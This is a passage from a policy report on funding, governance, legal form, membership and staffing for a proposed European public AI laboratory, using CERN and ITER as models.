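ITER's host pays far more than anyone else. Under the 2005 deal, Europe took on half the cost, including a tenth that France would pay, and the other five members took 10 per cent each. When India joined that December, the shares added up to 110 per cent. The members kept these shares and treated the extra 10 per cent as a reserve, which they could spend only by unanimous decision.

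CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income. According to CERN, the 25 members together owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, and their contributions range from 252 million for Germany to 2 million for Estonia.

If Germany, France, Poland, Finland and Estonia founded an AI laboratory that cost €1 billion a year, they could split the cost in proportion to their CERN contributions. Together they pay 38.12 per cent of CERN's member contributions, and Germany alone pays 20.44 per cent, so Germany would pay 20.44 divided by 38.12, or 53.6 per cent, of the laboratory's cost. The table compares this rule with equal shares and with ITER's ratio, in which the host pays five times as much as each other member. The host in this example is Finland, which has cold air and cheap electricity.

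| Country | CERN's rule (€ million a year) | Equal shares | ITER's ratio, Finland as host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 536.2 | 200 | 111.1 |
| France | 340.1 | 200 | 111.1 |
| Poland | 86.9 | 200 | 111.1 |
| Finland | 32.4 | 200 | 555.6 |
| Estonia | 4.4 | 200 | 111.1 |

Estonia could afford membership only under CERN's rule. Under ITER's ratio, Finland would pay 17 times its income-based share as host, so the ratio suits a host as large as the EU but not a small country with a good site. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a milder version of ITER's approach, in which host countries might pay for the infrastructure on their territory.

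If the laboratory also copied CERN's voting rule, Germany would have a different complaint, because it would pay more than half the bill and have one vote in five. ITER's founders compromised. During construction, Europe has three votes, the six other members have one each, and a decision needs six votes. The other members can therefore overrule Europe only if all six agree, and Europe needs the support of three of them to pass anything.

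### Paying in parts

ITER's members agreed to provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources in kind, as finished components and seconded staff, and divided the components into about 90 packages. Each member has an agency that orders its share from domestic companies. Governments like this system because most of the money stays in the country and their companies learn to make difficult components.

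The drawback is that the central team has to assemble a machine from parts it did not buy. If engineers change the design of one component, they may have to renegotiate with several national agencies, each with its own budget and contractors. In 2005 the Max Planck institute expected ITER to start operating in about ten years. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and estimated the additional cost at €5 billion. They had found that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not fit together well enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked.

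In-kind payment also hides the total cost, because members do not have to report what they spend on their parts. In 2018 an American energy official estimated ITER's construction cost at $65 billion, while ITER still put it at about $22 billion. It is hard to say how much of the overrun comes from the payment system, since the pandemic also caused delays and nobody had built such a reactor before.

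CERN gets cash and buys most of what it needs itself, but its members monitor which countries' companies win the contracts. *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* explains how CERN scores each country by dividing its share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 2 per cent of the budget and wins 1 per cent of the contracts scores 0.5, and CERN calls any score below 1 "poorly balanced". Companies from such countries get some preference in later tenders. This gives governments part of what they want from in-kind payment and leaves CERN in charge of its purchases.

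EFAI's governments have chosen a system closer to ITER's, since they plan to contribute computing time rather than cash. An old chip does much less work in an hour than a new one, so they will need a common measure of what each country contributes. They also have to decide who gets priority when a national computer is busy. If each country reserves a little time on its own machine, EFAI could run many small experiments but might never have enough chips in one place for a large training run.

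### Legal forms

A European AI laboratory could take one of five main legal forms. Governments can sign a treaty, as they did for CERN and ITER. They can set up a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), a form the EU created in 2009 for shared scientific facilities. They can also use a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the newer form EFAI's founders chose. The EU can create a joint undertaking like EuroHPC. Public bodies can also buy shares in an ordinary company.

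| Form | Speed | Security of funding | Independence | Possible members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Usually years | High, because states bind themselves under international law | High | Any state the founders accept |
| ERIC | Needs a Commission decision but no ratification | Depends on each member's budget | Fairly high | States and intergovernmental organisations |
| EDIC | Recently 4 to 12 months from application | Depends on each member's budget | Fairly high, but EU states keep control | EU states, plus some other countries and companies |
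| Joint undertaking | EuroHPC took 10 months from proposal | Good until the EU's seven-year budget ends | Lower, because the Commission helps govern it | The EU, participating countries, often industry |
| Company | Weeks to register | Low, because shareholders can refuse to invest more | Depends on the shareholders | Anyone the shareholders admit |

A treaty organisation can begin work before ratification. CERN's founders did this with a provisional council, and ITER's members signed a separate arrangement to apply their agreement provisionally. The Centre for Future Generations rejected a treaty as too slow, but it points out that CERN's members commit for at least seven years, which no pilot programme can offer.

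An ERIC would suit a laboratory for academic research. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 December 2014* (2014) allows one ERIC, which combines observations from radio telescopes in several countries, to admit EU members, other countries and intergovernmental organisations, but does not list companies. An ERIC can also do only limited commercial work. CAIRNE might consider these limits an advantage, but a developer that wants to license its models would not.

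An institution can also combine a company with a treaty. The European XFEL, a large X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit company under German law. Public bodies from several countries own its shares, and their governments signed a convention to support it.

Under the EDIC's rules, EU states must jointly hold most of the votes, however much the other members pay (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)574*, 2022). Schwarz Digits and AMD could therefore provide most of EFAI's cash and still not outvote the seven countries. A government's liability for the consortium's debts is limited to its own contribution unless the members agree otherwise. This makes it easier for governments to join but gives lenders and staff less assurance.

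EFAI's opening date depends partly on how quickly the Commission approves it. France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands applied for a consortium on open digital tools on 8 July 2025, and the Commission set it up 113 days later (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170*, 2025). Greece, Croatia, Hungary and Poland waited almost a year for theirs (European Commission, *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2414*, 2025). If EFAI's founders had applied on the day of the launch, they would have a legal entity in late March 2027 at the faster pace, just in time for the planned opening in the second quarter. At the slower pace, they would wait until the end of November.

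A proposal can become law quickly and still take months to put into practice. On 15 July 2025, the Commission proposed extending EuroHPC to gigafactories, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). Ministers adopted the change on 16 January 2026, which is quick for EU law (Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026)), but companies could not bid until the end of July.

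An EDIC's members can close it and transfer its activities to another legal entity. EFAI could therefore start as an EDIC and later become the treaty organisation that CAIRNE wants, if its members found it worth keeping.

### Switzerland, Britain and Canada

In early 2025 Switzerland, which hosts CERN, learned that it might be excluded from the "CERN for AI" that von der Leyen had announced in Paris. A Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was "normally" for EU countries and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that the EU might keep non-members out, as it does with some strategic cybersecurity projects. The Swiss government had not asked Brussels for a role, though its communications ministry was "generally open" to one.

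Switzerland's position has improved since then. In November 2025 it signed an agreement with the EU that covers Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, the EU's funding programme for digital technology. Its two federal institutes of technology are now partners in ELAI, the virtual institute that won RAISE funding a year later.

The agreement also helps Switzerland meet the conditions for joining an EDIC, EFAI's legal form. A country outside the EU may take part in an EDIC's project if it is associated with a suitable EU digital programme and its participation is necessary for the project to reach the EU's digital goals. Switzerland meets the first condition and could argue that its supercomputer and researchers meet the second. But it was not among EFAI's founders, and the consortium's statutes would have to allow members from outside the EU.

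The Commission's 2025 proposal would set stricter rules for gigafactories. Only an organisation based in an EU member state could host one, and foreign-controlled companies would get access on terms the EU had agreed with their country (EU Monitor).

Britain has been associated with Horizon Europe since 2024 and joined EuroHPC that year, but it has not joined Digital Europe. Whether Horizon Europe counts as a digital programme for the purposes of an EDIC is debatable. Canada, which paid €99.3 million to join part of Horizon Europe, according to the Centre for Future Generations, would face the same question. Its record on ITER is not encouraging either, since it withdrew once its proposed site had no chance of being chosen.

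All three countries also depend on agreements that can lapse. Switzerland belonged to ITER only through its association with Euratom, the EU's nuclear research body, and lost that association in 2021 when its wider talks with the EU broke down. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, the year EFAI is due to open, so non-EU partners will need new terms almost immediately. A treaty would protect them better by making them members in their own right.

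### A closed circle or an open one

The scientific case for admitting these countries is strong. London, Zurich and Toronto are among the main centres of AI research, and a laboratory that excludes their countries has fewer people to hire and fewer budgets to draw on. "The bigger the group, the more successful it will be," Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations told Swissinfo.

However, each new member adds people who could copy a model or pass on a method, and another government that must agree to any change. This matters far more for a laboratory that keeps its most capable models secret, as the Centre's would, than for one that publishes everything.

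The Centre therefore proposed two levels of membership. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part in basic research or use models that run on the laboratory's own computers. An existing member would sponsor and negotiate with each applicant, a method the Centre borrowed from a trade agreement between Singapore and its partners. Admission rules would need large majorities among both the founders and the whole membership.

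It also wanted rules for suspending and expelling members. Russia's case shows why they are needed. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER kept Russia as a full member, and could hardly have expelled it without finding another supplier for the parts Russia makes. A laboratory that relied on one member's computers would have the same difficulty, so in-kind contributions make both construction and expulsion harder.

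Two levels of membership will not satisfy everyone, because a country may pay for partial membership and then see the research it cares about move into the secure section as models become more capable. The founders could reduce that risk by stating in advance which capabilities would trigger restrictions. The Centre suggests something similar for the laboratory's security rules.

### Public money only, or companies too?

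Commission officials want companies to share the cost because the EU cannot pay for large computing centres alone. A 2026 EU regulation requires other members of EuroHPC to at least match any extra EU money for gigafactories. The Commission hopes investors will contribute enough for each public euro to buy three euros' worth of machines. In return for its money, the EU gets a share of the computing time, which it can pass on to start-ups and researchers.

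In a proposal published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argues that this serves the public because scientists and public services will also be able to use the gigafactories. But investors need paying customers, and research groups are seldom the best ones. In a letter summarised in the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter*, national AI associations warned that public money could deepen Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. They wanted European start-ups, smaller companies and research institutes to come first.

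CAIRNE avoids these conflicts by insisting on public money. A publicly funded laboratory such as CERN can study questions with no market, publish results that help its sponsors' competitors, and carry on when investors lose interest. But governments may provide too little money or cut the budget after an election, and companies would have no stake in saving the laboratory. Without its companies, EFAI would lose €160 million a year and have little cash of its own.

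Not everyone at CAIRNE describes companies as a threat. Ricardo Chavarriaga, who heads its Swiss office, told Swissinfo that cooperation between public bodies and companies, including small ones, could distinguish Europe from the United States, where large technology companies dominate. Such cooperation is compatible with public funding, because a company can use a laboratory's results or work with its scientists without paying for the laboratory.

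The law on EDICs allows private contributions if they serve the project's public purpose and, "where relevant", support open access to its results. EFAI's statutes will also have to specify who owns its inventions. EFAI will not be open in practice if sponsors get first use of everything valuable, but if they get nothing, companies would seem to have little reason to renew their support after five years.

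### What researchers cost

Private money looks most attractive when the laboratory starts hiring. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations assumed that the laboratory's staff would earn an average of €500,000 a year, but the highest basic salary for an EU official is roughly €300,000. OpenAI's share awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That year Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Paying three people on those terms would take all the money that EFAI's companies have promised per year.

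A public laboratory cannot win that contest and probably shouldn't try. Under a more realistic plan for 2026, it would pay a few leading scientists several times the public pay scale. If EFAI spent all of its €160 million on staff and paid 20 people €3 million each, it could still afford 200 others at €500,000. Governments would have to defend salaries ten times those of their most senior officials, and university researchers on ordinary pay might resent them.

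The laboratory would also need a legal form that lets it set its own salaries and hire quickly. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts the EU's AI Office, which had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser, with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which hired quickly by cutting through the usual procedures.

Secondment, or borrowing staff from other employers, is cheaper than hiring them directly. ITER planned to employ only about half of its staff directly and to borrow the rest from its members. An AI laboratory could borrow researchers from universities and companies, with the home employer paying part of the salary. That might bring in people the laboratory could not otherwise afford, but researchers who expect to return to a company may be reluctant to publish anything that would help that company's competitors.
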